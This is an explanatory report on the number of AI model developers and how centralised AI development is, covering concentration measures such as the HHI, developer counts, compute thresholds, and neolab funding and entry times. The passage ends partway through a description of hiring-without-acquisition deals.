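# The growing number of AI developers and the balance between centralised and decentralised AI development

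## What do centralised and decentralised AI development mean, and how are they measured?

AI development means building general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write text, produce software and answer questions across many subjects. A developer is an organisation that trains such models itself. This excludes a firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI developer" for both. A frontier developer is one whose best model matches or comes close to the most capable model available at the time.

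AI development is centralised to the extent that a few organisations control it, and decentralised to the extent that control is spread over many. Since 2023 the number of developers has grown several-fold. The cost of building the best models has also risen, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth in the number of developers should spread control, while rising costs should concentrate it. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on how control is defined and which part of AI development is being controlled.

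### How developers build a large model

A large AI model needs processors that do thousands of calculations at the same time, mostly the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs. Producing these chips depends on a few specialised firms: ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and SK Hynix in South Korea supplies fast memory. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google put the chips into data centres, arrange the electricity supply, and rent computing power to others.

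At this point the developer takes over, using its own data centre or renting capacity in someone else's. Its staff and contractors gather text, images and code, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and low-quality material. Its researchers choose the model's design and training method. The next step, pre-training, uses the most computing power. Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process the data for weeks or months, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters in response to its mistakes. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine its output, and the most important are the weights. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

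Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. It takes fewer chips and more labour. People rate the model's answers, or an automatic checker rewards correct mathematics and working code. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent improvement has come increasingly from this stage and from letting models calculate for longer before they answer, rather than from size alone. This affects who can compete, because the last stage, serving customers, also requires chips, and a model that reasons at length uses much more computing power per answer. A developer with enough computing power for one good training run may still not have enough to sell the result.

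Economists usually divide the AI supply chain into five layers. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, list them as hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models) and applications. Some companies work in one layer, while others are vertically integrated, meaning they span several. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, place Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent in most or all of the five. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models but sell little computing power or cloud service to others. A count of "AI companies" can therefore include firms that do not develop models. *The geography of AI firms* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, maps 1,246 AI-producing firms across 32 economies and includes firms from any of the five layers.

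New developers can avoid some of the work of training a model by using open-weight models or distillation. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users get a trained model without paying for the training run, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies they have downloaded. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. Because the student needs only the teacher's outputs, distillation works even when the teacher's weights are secret. But it requires an existing teacher, so on its own it helps developers get closer to the frontier without advancing it.

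### Four meanings of "decentralised"

Computer scientists have used the word "decentralised" for more than half a century without agreeing on a definition. In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) argue that anyone who calls a system decentralised has to specify in what respect, such as ownership or authority. Their running example is federated learning, in which many devices each train on their own data and send updates to a central server, which merges them. Machine-learning papers often call this decentralised because the data stay on the devices, but every device depends on the one server. Adding more devices would not change that, which is why Szeląg and colleagues object to measuring decentralisation by counting participants.

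In talk about AI development, the word can stand for at least four separate claims:

1. Many developers exist.
2. Several developers have models of comparable capability.
3. Many separate owners hold the inputs, above all chips and data centres.
4. Users and countries do not depend on a few suppliers, and could go elsewhere if one of them raised prices, cut them off or failed.

The number of AI developers can grow without more of them reaching the top or ownership of the inputs spreading. Suppose thirty start-ups each train a model that is two years behind the leaders, and all rent their chips from the same three cloud companies. There are thirty more developers, but no more at the top than before, and the cloud companies still own the chips and have thirty more customers. The actual figures look somewhat like this. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the Organisation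 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, reports about five times as many developers of language models in April 2026 as in January 2024. It also lists strong concentration of computing power, data and skills among the risks to competition.

Movement in the other direction is possible too. Two leading developers could merge in the same year that several new chipmakers break into the market, and then inputs would spread while the number of developers fell. Or a single developer could publish its weights. A hospital that runs the downloaded model on its own machines no longer needs anyone's permission to keep using it, though the number of developers is the same as before. (The hospital does still need someone to train the next version.)

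Decentralised training is a technical method for splitting one training run across many machines or sites, and it differs from decentralised development. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats it as a possible way for a wider range of people to pool their computing power, perhaps including consumer graphics cards. This could increase the number of developers. But a company that uses the method to spread a run across five of its own data centres still has full control of the run.

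The terms "multipolar" and "unipolar", also used in international relations, describe only how actors compare in capability. A field is multipolar when several actors have comparable capability, and unipolar when one actor is far ahead of all the others. The number of actors alone does not determine which it is. A field of forty developers is unipolar if one of them is three years ahead of the rest, and three developers with similar capability are enough to make a field multipolar.

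Competition economists care about how centralised AI development is because it can affect prices, innovation and choice. The OECD estimates that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, even though it calls the market highly oligopolistic. Its main concern is whether the market will stay contestable, meaning that new firms can still enter and customers can still switch. More competition does not always lead to more innovation. Frost and colleagues cite earlier research in which innovation peaks at an intermediate level of competition, but say it is hard to tell where AI sits relative to that peak.

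People concerned with AI risk have conflicting worries about the number of developers. Several developers of similar strength may race, each cutting safety work to avoid falling behind. Alternatively, a very small number of developers may gain a great deal of political and economic power. An economist might welcome a new developer that worries a safety researcher, and safety researchers might also disagree among themselves about it.

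### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of how concentrated a market is, and the one that US competition authorities use, is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Take each firm's percentage share of the market, $s_i$, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. Squaring the shares and adding them gives 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market with a single firm has the maximum index of 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms has an index near zero. US agencies generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2010 guidelines set the upper threshold at 2,500. The threshold is a convention for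 screening mergers and doesn't mark an abrupt change in the market itself.

Few people have any feel for what an HHI of 1,800 is like, so it helps to turn the index upside down. The effective number of firms is

$$N = \frac{10{,}000}{\text{HHI}}$$

which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. The current mark of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms, and the old mark of 2,500 to exactly four.

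In a market of five equal firms, each has a 20% share, so the HHI is 5 × 400 = 2,000 and the effective number is five. If twenty entrants win 10% of the market between them, or 0.5% each, the original five are left with 18% each and the HHI falls to 5 × 324 + 20 × 0.25 = 1,625. The last column of the table shows what happens if the same twenty entrants win half of the market instead.

| | Before entry | Entrants win 10% | Entrants win 50% |
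|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of each original firm | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| Share of each entrant | none | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| HHI | 2,000 | 1,625 | 625 |
| Effective number of firms | 5 | 6.2 | 16 |

When twenty entrants win 10% of a market from five equal firms, the number of firms goes up fivefold, but the effective number rises only from 5 to 6.2. This is because the index squares each firm's share. An original firm is 36 times as large as an entrant but adds 1,296 times as much to the index, and all twenty entrants together add five points. It would be accurate to report a transformed industry based on the number of firms, or to report that five firms still have 90% of the market based on their shares. The market has also fallen below the threshold for "highly concentrated", which is a reason not to rely too heavily on that threshold.

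The index has limits that matter a lot for AI. One is that the score depends on which kind of share is measured. Akimitsu calculates it several ways. Developers score about 490, or about 20 effective firms, when measured by the number of frontier models they released in 2025. They score about 1,150, or about nine effective firms, when measured by usage in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Neither score measures capability or revenue. Counting releases gives a developer that publishes ten small models ten times the weight of one that publishes a single large model, and OpenRouter is only one platform, whose customers may not resemble other AI users.

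The same releases look very fragmented when grouped by firm but very concentrated when grouped by country. Of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American organisations 68. Those two shares alone put the HHI slightly above 4,000, or about two and a half effective countries. Akimitsu's figure for 2026 is higher, at over 5,500, but it is based on only 23 models.

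The answer also depends on how the market is defined. Counting 164 models in a single year as "frontier" is generous. If only three developers' models can handle a customer's difficult programming job, that customer is buying in a market of three, regardless of how many other models are on the list. If those three developers had equal shares, the HHI would be 3,333, far into the highly concentrated range, even though a field with three equally capable leaders is multipolar. Usage shares also exclude models that developers keep for their own use, so they could miss a developer whose internal model puts it well ahead of everyone else.

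Concentration and market power are different things. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Draft Merger Guidelines* reports that the Commission's 2026 draft defines market power as the ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level for some time, or to hold quality, choice or innovation below it. A developer with 60% of customers has little of that power if they can all move to a rival in an afternoon. A high share may also simply mean that one firm makes a better product. Akimitsu takes this point from the economist Carl Shapiro, who holds that one has to ask, market by market, why concentration rose. Concentration figures can also understate market power. Ten developers with 10% each have an HHI of 1,000, even if all ten rent their chips from one company that could shut them off.

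## How many serious AI developers are there, and how has the number changed?

The number of AI developers ranges from three to more than 150, depending on the criterion used. The higher figure counts every organisation that has released at least one documented model, and it grew fastest in 2023. The lower figure counts only organisations that have at some point had the most capable model in the world. The number has risen since 2023 under every criterion, but by much more under the looser ones.

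*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) uses the widest definition of an AI developer, based on a Stanford University catalogue of foundation models. The OECD counts developers of language models and, separately, those whose models offer the best performance for their price. In October 2024 the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra counted the companies whose models had surpassed OpenAI's original GPT-4, released in March 2023. Their figure appears in *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models, lists those trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, and ranks models by capability.

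| What a developer must have | Earlier count | Later count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A documented foundation model | over 110 (end of 2023) | over 150 (end of 2024) | Cebrian and colleagues |
| A language model in active use | 9 (January 2024) | 47 (April 2026) | OECD |
| A model better than the original GPT-4 | 0 (March 2023) | 14 (October 2024) | INET |
| A model trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP | 0 (end of 2022) | 12 (mid-2025) | Epoch AI |
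| A model on the price-performance frontier | 2 (about 2023) | 8 (2026) | OECD |
| A record on Epoch's Capabilities Index | 1 (March 2023) | 3 (June 2026) | Epoch AI |

The dates differ from row to row, so each row is a separate measurement and the differences between rows mean little.

### Developers with a model on offer

The catalogue that Cebrian and colleagues used lists 418 models released between January 2018 and February 2025. Before 2021, no more than two new producers appeared in any year. In 2023, 95 organisations released their first model. The total number of producers includes universities and open-source groups as well as companies. It is cumulative, so an organisation that released one model in 2023 and then stopped is still counted.

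The OECD uses a much narrower definition. It counted nine developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, when the Stanford catalogue already listed more than 110 organisations. By April 2026, the OECD's count had risen to 47. The number of active models rose much faster, from 22 to 453, so the average per developer increased from between two and three to nearly ten. Epoch AI lists four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 alone. More complete records could also explain part of the rise, since small developers are easy to miss.

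The number of developers that reach what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier has grown from two to eight in three years. To draw this frontier, the OECD takes the text models available in a given month and scores each one's quality with a weighted index of its results on common industry benchmarks. It then looks up the price per token (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) that customers pay to use the model through the cloud. The frontier is the line through the cheapest model at each level of quality.

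Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, model B scores 45 and costs $1, and model C scores 58 and costs $12. A and B are on the frontier. C is far more capable than B, but it is not on the frontier because A is both better and cheaper. A developer with a cheap, middling model can therefore be on the frontier while one with nearly the best model in the world is not. Price per token is also an imperfect guide to the cost of a job, since AI agents (programs that work through many steps on their own) use far more tokens per task. The frontier does capture turnover well. Models stay on it for only a few months, and the OECD finds that both large technology companies and specialised AI firms lose their places.

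### Developers that have trained a very large model

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that pose systemic risks. Twelve developers trained them. OpenAI has eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco have one each. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33, and the effective number of developers, which weights each developer by its share of the models, is about seven.

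Many of the compute figures behind this list are estimates. If a developer discloses a model's parameter count and the size of its training data, Epoch can calculate the compute fairly well, because training takes a roughly fixed number of operations per parameter for each piece of data. For some other models, such as GPT-4, it works from the number of chips and the length of the run. Several developers disclose too little for either method, so Epoch works backwards from benchmark scores:

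1. It collects the scores of models whose training compute is known, and for each benchmark fits an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score.
2. It fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because newer methods get higher scores from the same compute.
3. It reads off the compute that corresponds to each of the undisclosed model's scores and takes the median.

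Epoch tested this by hiding the known compute of one model at a time and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the estimate was $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

An error of that size matters for models close to the threshold. Epoch estimates both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro at $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, and dividing that by 2.2 would put both below the threshold. Anthropic and Google have other models on the list, so the number of developers is more reliable than the number of models. But Aramco and Huawei are each on the list because of one model, estimated at $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate, and Epoch includes them because of their performance and their developers' computing resources. Three of those eight generate video rather than text.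 Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

Training compute would be a poor measure of capability even if the figures were perfect. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are missing from the list, although both have strong models. Epoch AI later estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, just under the list's threshold. It scores 149.7 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o used about four times as much training compute but scores 129.3.

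### Why fixed thresholds fill up

The fourteen companies Korinek and Vipra counted had all surpassed GPT-4 within 19 months of its release. Passing GPT-4 was a useful test of a strong developer in October 2024, but a developer that only matches it today is years behind the leaders. Any fixed threshold, whether of capability or compute, becomes outdated in the same way.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) attributes the growth in the compute used for the largest training run to three factors. Spending on hardware has been rising about threefold a year, the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, and runs are getting somewhat longer. Together, these multiply the compute of the largest run by about 4.6 each year. At that rate, a threshold that only the leader can reach this year will be almost 100 times smaller than the leader's largest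 run three years later. A developer that always trains at a tenth of the leader's scale would pass the same threshold about 18 months after the leader. Models that pass the threshold remain in the count permanently.

Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. GPT-4's original training run took 90 to 100 days on what was then one of the largest clusters in the world.

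The number of models above the lower mark of $10^{23}$ FLOP has already grown in this way. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaGo Master was the first to pass it, in 2017. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found 81 models above the mark by spring 2024 and estimated that a training run of that size cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. About a year later, Epoch AI counted at least 324.

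A relative threshold changes as the largest training run grows. One might count, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares the two kinds of threshold, using Epoch's database for the past and a simulation for the future. The forecasts in this table are medians.

| Models | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 (forecast) | 2028 (forecast) |
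|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, running total | 2 | 9 | 29 | 54 | | |
| Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 45 | 165 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new each year | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

Part of the contrast comes from comparing running totals with yearly numbers. But the forecast number of models added each year above $10^{25}$ FLOP also rises, from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number of models near the largest run hardly changes. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP and 7 to 35 within a factor of ten of the largest run. When they applied their method to 2020–2023, all the actual counts fell inside the intervals, though some were near the edges.

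The relative count stays flat for a reason that a short calculation brings out. Let $C$ be all the compute that goes into training the year's released models, and let $M$ be the compute of the largest one. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models of size $m$ or smaller used a share of $C$ close to $m/M$. Equal ranges of size therefore get equal amounts of compute, and the number of models at a given size is proportional to $1/m$. The number within a factor of ten of the largest is then

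$$N \approx \frac{C}{M}\int_{M/10}^{M}\frac{dm}{m} = \frac{\ln 10}{L} \approx \frac{2.3}{L}$$

where $L = M/C$ is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 had a share of 46%, which gives five models, and the real number was seven. In 2022 Google's Minerva had 15%, which gives 15, against a real 16. The formula does worse for 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra had about 37%: it gives six, and there were eleven.

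Total compute can grow a hundredfold without changing $N$, as long as $L$ stays the same. Kumar and Manning draw $L$ from the same distribution, mostly between 5% and 50%, for every year from 2025 to 2028, so their flat forecast follows largely from this assumption. The forecast is a good argument that more computing power does not by itself put more models near the top, but it is much weaker evidence that the number near the top will hold steady, because $L$ could change. If the largest run used half of all training compute, the formula would give about five models, and at 5% it would give 46.

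Epoch AI uses a different method and is just as uncertain about the number of models near the frontier. Its median projection is that more than 200 notable models will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute by 2030, up from about ten by 2026. It also projects 11 new models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, based on a historical growth rate of 11% a year. But it describes this trend as weak, and its two alternative scenarios give 3 and 56 new models. In the scenario with 3, only one or two developers keep up the investment.

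These forecasts count models rather than developers. Since the leading developers often train several models of this size, fifteen models a year might come from half as many developers. The forecasts have also become hard to check, because Epoch AI's data to June 2026 has no training compute figures for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Developers that have held the record

Capability is a better basis than compute for counting the developers at the very top. Epoch's Capabilities Index draws on more than 50 benchmarks and covers 168 models released since the start of 2023. A model takes the lead if it scores higher than every earlier model.

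Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led the index between March 2023 and June 2026. All three are American, and Epoch AI finds that no model from another country has led since 2023. Large-scale training alone was not enough to join them. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used an estimated $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than any other model with an estimate on Epoch's mid-2025 list, but it did not overtake OpenAI's o1.

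GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was o1's 98 days. This faster turnover is probably a sign of fiercer competition, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared, and that the steps from one leader to the next have since become smaller as well as quicker.

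The seven-week figure is for a single model, and a developer can stay in the lead for five or six months by replacing its own model with a newer one. OpenAI led for 194 consecutive days from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. In 2025 its o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led in turn from June until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them in November.

Some changes of leader are also too small to mean much. Epoch counts any increase in score as a new lead, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro for first place, by 161 points to 160. In the data behind Epoch's count of leaders, GPT-5.5 Pro is still ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. The uncertainty interval for each score spans more than ten points,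 so it is safer to treat the two models as tied.

The number of developers near the top depends on how near they must be. With OpenAI and Anthropic level at 161, the best scores of seven others in Epoch AI's data to June 2026 were:

| Developer | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 |
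| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

OpenAI's best models had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and 154.7 that December, so the seven were roughly where OpenAI had been in the second half of 2025. There were two frontier developers in June 2026 if the definition requires near-equality with the leader, and at least nine if it allows a gap of a year.

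### How concentrated are the releases?

AI development does not look concentrated when measured by the number of models released. Akimitsu's HHI was about 490 in 2025 and has stayed near 500 since 2022, although his sample grew from 30 models in 2022 to 164 in 2025. Many new developers have arrived, but releases are apparently about as spread out among developers as before.

Cebrian and colleagues find a similar pattern in the Stanford catalogue. The most prolific producer made about 17% of the models, the top eight together made about half, and more than a hundred smaller organisations made the rest. If the other seven in the top eight are of similar size, those shares also imply an HHI of about 500. The researchers' best estimate was that concentration in models fell by about 28% a year, but the 95% confidence interval included zero. They conclude that centralisation has been broadly stable,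 which is a stronger claim than this result supports. A fall of 28% a year would be very large, and a few years of data are not enough to distinguish it from no change.

Counting releases makes AI development look less concentrated than it is, because most organisations in these catalogues make small models, and a university's small model counts as much as one that used thousands of times as much compute. Concentration rises when only larger models are counted. The effective number of developers is about 20 across Akimitsu's sample for 2025, but about seven on Epoch's list of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP.

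Weighting each model by its training compute makes the difference even larger. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used about 90% of all training compute. Gemini Ultra used about 37%, and the square of that share is almost 1,400. That one model would have been enough to put the industry above the US threshold for moderate concentration, even though 95 organisations released their first model that year.

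## How fast do new developers arrive, and what becomes of them?

The youngest companies near the frontier were founded in 2023 and took about one and a half to two years to get there. Investors have since put tens of billions of dollars into newer laboratories, but by autumn 2026 none of the best known seems to have released a comparable model. Few developers have gone bankrupt. More often, their key staff join a larger company, and sometimes the original company stays in business without them.

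### Three ways in

Researchers who left a leading AI developer founded many of the others. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* cites Cohere, which a former Google researcher co-founded in 2019, and Anthropic, which seven people left OpenAI to start in 2021. The investment firm Leonis Capital gives one reason for such departures in a report that Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) carries in Chinese: large developers ration computing power among their researchers, and a researcher who believes in an idea more strongly than the employer does can now ask outside investors to pay for the chips.

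Other developers start with money from a rich founder or parent company. Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023, and the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek the same year. Such a developer can train large models for years before it needs outside investors or paying customers.

Established technology companies can also start training models of their own. Xiaomi makes phones and cars, and Meituan runs China's largest food-delivery service. They already employ engineers and earn money elsewhere, and they can put a model to use in their own products even if nobody else ever buys it. (Governments pay for some entrants too. SPRIND (2026), the German innovation agency, chose ten European teams in July that can each get up to €26.5 million.)

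The routes overlap a good deal. Musk recruited xAI's first team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading developers, and Anthropic has raised billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

### How long entry takes

The time from founding to a competitive model depends on what counts as competitive. In the table below, a model is competitive if it was at least as capable on release as the model that led Epoch's Capabilities Index a year earlier. The index starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, so models released within a year of GPT-4 are also compared with it.

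| Developer | Route | Start | First competitive model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Departing researchers | early 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | about 37 |
| xAI | Rich founder | March 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 17 |
| Mistral | Departing researchers | April 2023 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 15 |
| Xiaomi | Existing company | April 2023 | MiMo-V2-Flash, December 2025 | 32 |
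| Meituan | Existing company | June 2023 | LongCat-Flash, September 2025 | 27 |
| DeepSeek | Parent company | July 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 17 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Departing researchers | June 2024 | none known by October 2026 | 28 so far |
| Thinking Machines | Departing researchers | February 2025 | none known by October 2026 | 20 so far |
| Discovery Loop | Departing researchers | August 2026 | none by December 2026 | 4 so far |

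Xiaomi's start is the month it formed a large-model team, and Meituan's is the month it bought Light Year, a large-model start-up. Epoch's data date Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, but Anthropic released it on 4 March. Some of the other dates depend on close judgements about which models count. DeepSeek's V2.5, from September 2024, did better than GPT-4 on some tests and worse on others. Xiaomi's small MiMo-7B, from April 2025, was strong in mathematics and programming but weaker elsewhere. Counting those two models would shorten DeepSeek's time by three months and Xiaomi's by eight.

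Anthropic appears slowest mainly because it started two years before GPT-4 existed. It matched GPT-4 just under a year after that model's release, compared with 16 months for Mistral, 17 for xAI and 21 for DeepSeek. Established companies took longer than the start-ups of 2023, even though they had money and engineers from the beginning. The table includes only two established companies, so the difference could easily be chance, or they may have been in less of a hurry.

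These times cover only the developers that succeeded. The fourteen companies that had passed GPT-4 by October 2024 were only about one in ten of the organisations in the Stanford catalogue at the end of that year. Many of the others were university groups or makers of specialised models that never tried to pass it. A new developer's chance of becoming competitive is therefore much lower than the table might suggest, though nobody can estimate it well without knowing which developers were trying.

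### The neolabs

Since 2024 many departing researchers have founded neolabs, which are heavily funded start-ups that put research and model building before products and revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within four months. The company has now reportedly raised $8 billion, $5 billion of it from the chip designer Nvidia (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. The company reportedly raised $2 billion that July without having released an official product (Observer, 2025, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation*).

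Large first funding rounds have since become fairly common. Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, announced Discovery Loop with three colleagues on 5 August 2026. By 2 December it had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) lists Google's parent Alphabet among the investors. Dean has given no product or release date, and the company is its own first customer. Mirendil, whose chief executive co-led a research team at Google DeepMind, launched in June 2026 with $200 million. Rojas's *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026) reports that it raised another $1 billion five months later.

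Published counts of neolabs differ by a factor of four:

| Count | Labs | Money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, in Singh | 29 | $23 billion | Labs founded over two years |
| Radical Ventures | over 40 | $40 billion | Researcher-led labs, over about three years |
| Leonis Capital, in Sina Tech | 119 | $94.3 billion | Investment since 2024, in a much wider range of labs |

The narrowest and widest counts give almost the same average, about $790 million per lab, so the gap between their totals comes from how many labs each includes. Leonis includes companies that make humanoid robots, look for new drugs or build autonomous systems for armies. It also includes Mistral, which is older than the wave and reports annual recurring revenue of about $400 million. The wider count is the better measure of how much money researchers can raise outside the big companies. Even The Economist's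 29 may be too high as a count of new general-purpose developers.

Averages are also a poor guide to a typical neolab. If The Economist's $23 billion includes all of Safe Superintelligence's money, that one company has over a third of the total. Two of the three counts come from Leonis and Radical Ventures, investors with a financial interest in the boom. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025) reported that Leonis had raised $25 million to invest in AI start-ups. Radical Ventures has backed Cohere and co-led Discovery Loop's round.

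Most neolabs have no commercial product. Fewer than 35% of The Economist's 29 labs (ten at most) had one, and only slightly more than half had published any code. In the Leonis sample, 16 of the 119 (13%) had disclosed revenue, but the share with revenue is probably higher because private companies do not have to publish it.

Investors therefore have little evidence to use when they value neolabs. Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology start-ups, which also spend years on research before they earn anything. But biotechnology companies pass through fixed stages of clinical trials, with results that outsiders can see. Neolabs have no such stages, so their valuations change with the founders' reputations, new hires and deals for computing power. In late 2025, Thinking Machines sought money at a valuation of $50 billion, about four times its previous one, with little new public evidence about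 its research, but it did not complete the round.

A high valuation can help a start-up hire. A senior researcher at OpenAI or Google DeepMind may be offered tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to stay, and a start-up can compete only if investors value its shares highly. Funding totals are therefore a weak measure of progress, since part of the money is spent competing for a few thousand people.

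### How many neolabs are aiming at the frontier?

No available figure counts only the labs trying to build general-purpose frontier models, but funding gives a rough upper limit on their share. Radical Ventures classes $15 billion of the $40 billion, about 38%, as going to labs that pursue general intelligence. This includes developers of world models, which predict how an environment will change rather than which word comes next. Leonis puts 24 labs in a category that includes frontier developers selling access to their models, but also military and programming specialists.

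The label "frontier lab" is a poor guide to what a new developer does. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) called itself one at launch, but its business is designing chips with AI. Noeri, a company from Stanford that raised $110 million, adapts existing models and the software around them to a customer's particular tasks. Others hope to reach general intelligence at lower cost. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models on less data, and raised $1 billion without a product on sale, as Ámbito's *Neolabs* reported. If such an approach worked, a small lab might catch up with the leaders without matching their spending.

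Cost explains part of this avoidance. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) noted that many breakaway start-ups were choosing areas they thought the leaders had neglected, and that training one frontier-sized model could soon cost nearly $1 billion. Investors' potential returns are another reason. Leonis gives the example of a superintelligence lab that is worth $32 billion and needs another $15 billion before it earns anything. Even if it ends up worth $100 billion, someone who invests today gets back only about 2.5 times their money. A lab worth $1 billion that needs $300 million more would return about 87 times at the same final value.

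Few people expect most neolabs to reach the frontier. Radical Ventures doesn't expect it either, but argues that one success could pay for an entire portfolio. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital is harsher. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint carries, that the vast majority would end up only incrementally better than the alternatives, which would not be enough to matter.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

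A developer that runs short of money or computing power can sell itself, but since 2024 several have made a different kind of deal. Microsoft made the best-known early one with Inflection, a start-up whose chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had co-founded DeepMind. It usually goes like this:

1. The large company decides which people it wants, normally the founders and the best researchers, and offers them jobs.
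2. It pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The licence is typically non-exclusive, so the start-up keeps the right to use the technology and license it to others.
3. The start-up uses much of the fee to pay back its investors.
4. The remaining staff carry on under new managers, usually with a less ambitious plan.
5. Because the large company has not bought the start-up, the two sides do not treat the deal as a merger that needs approval in advance.

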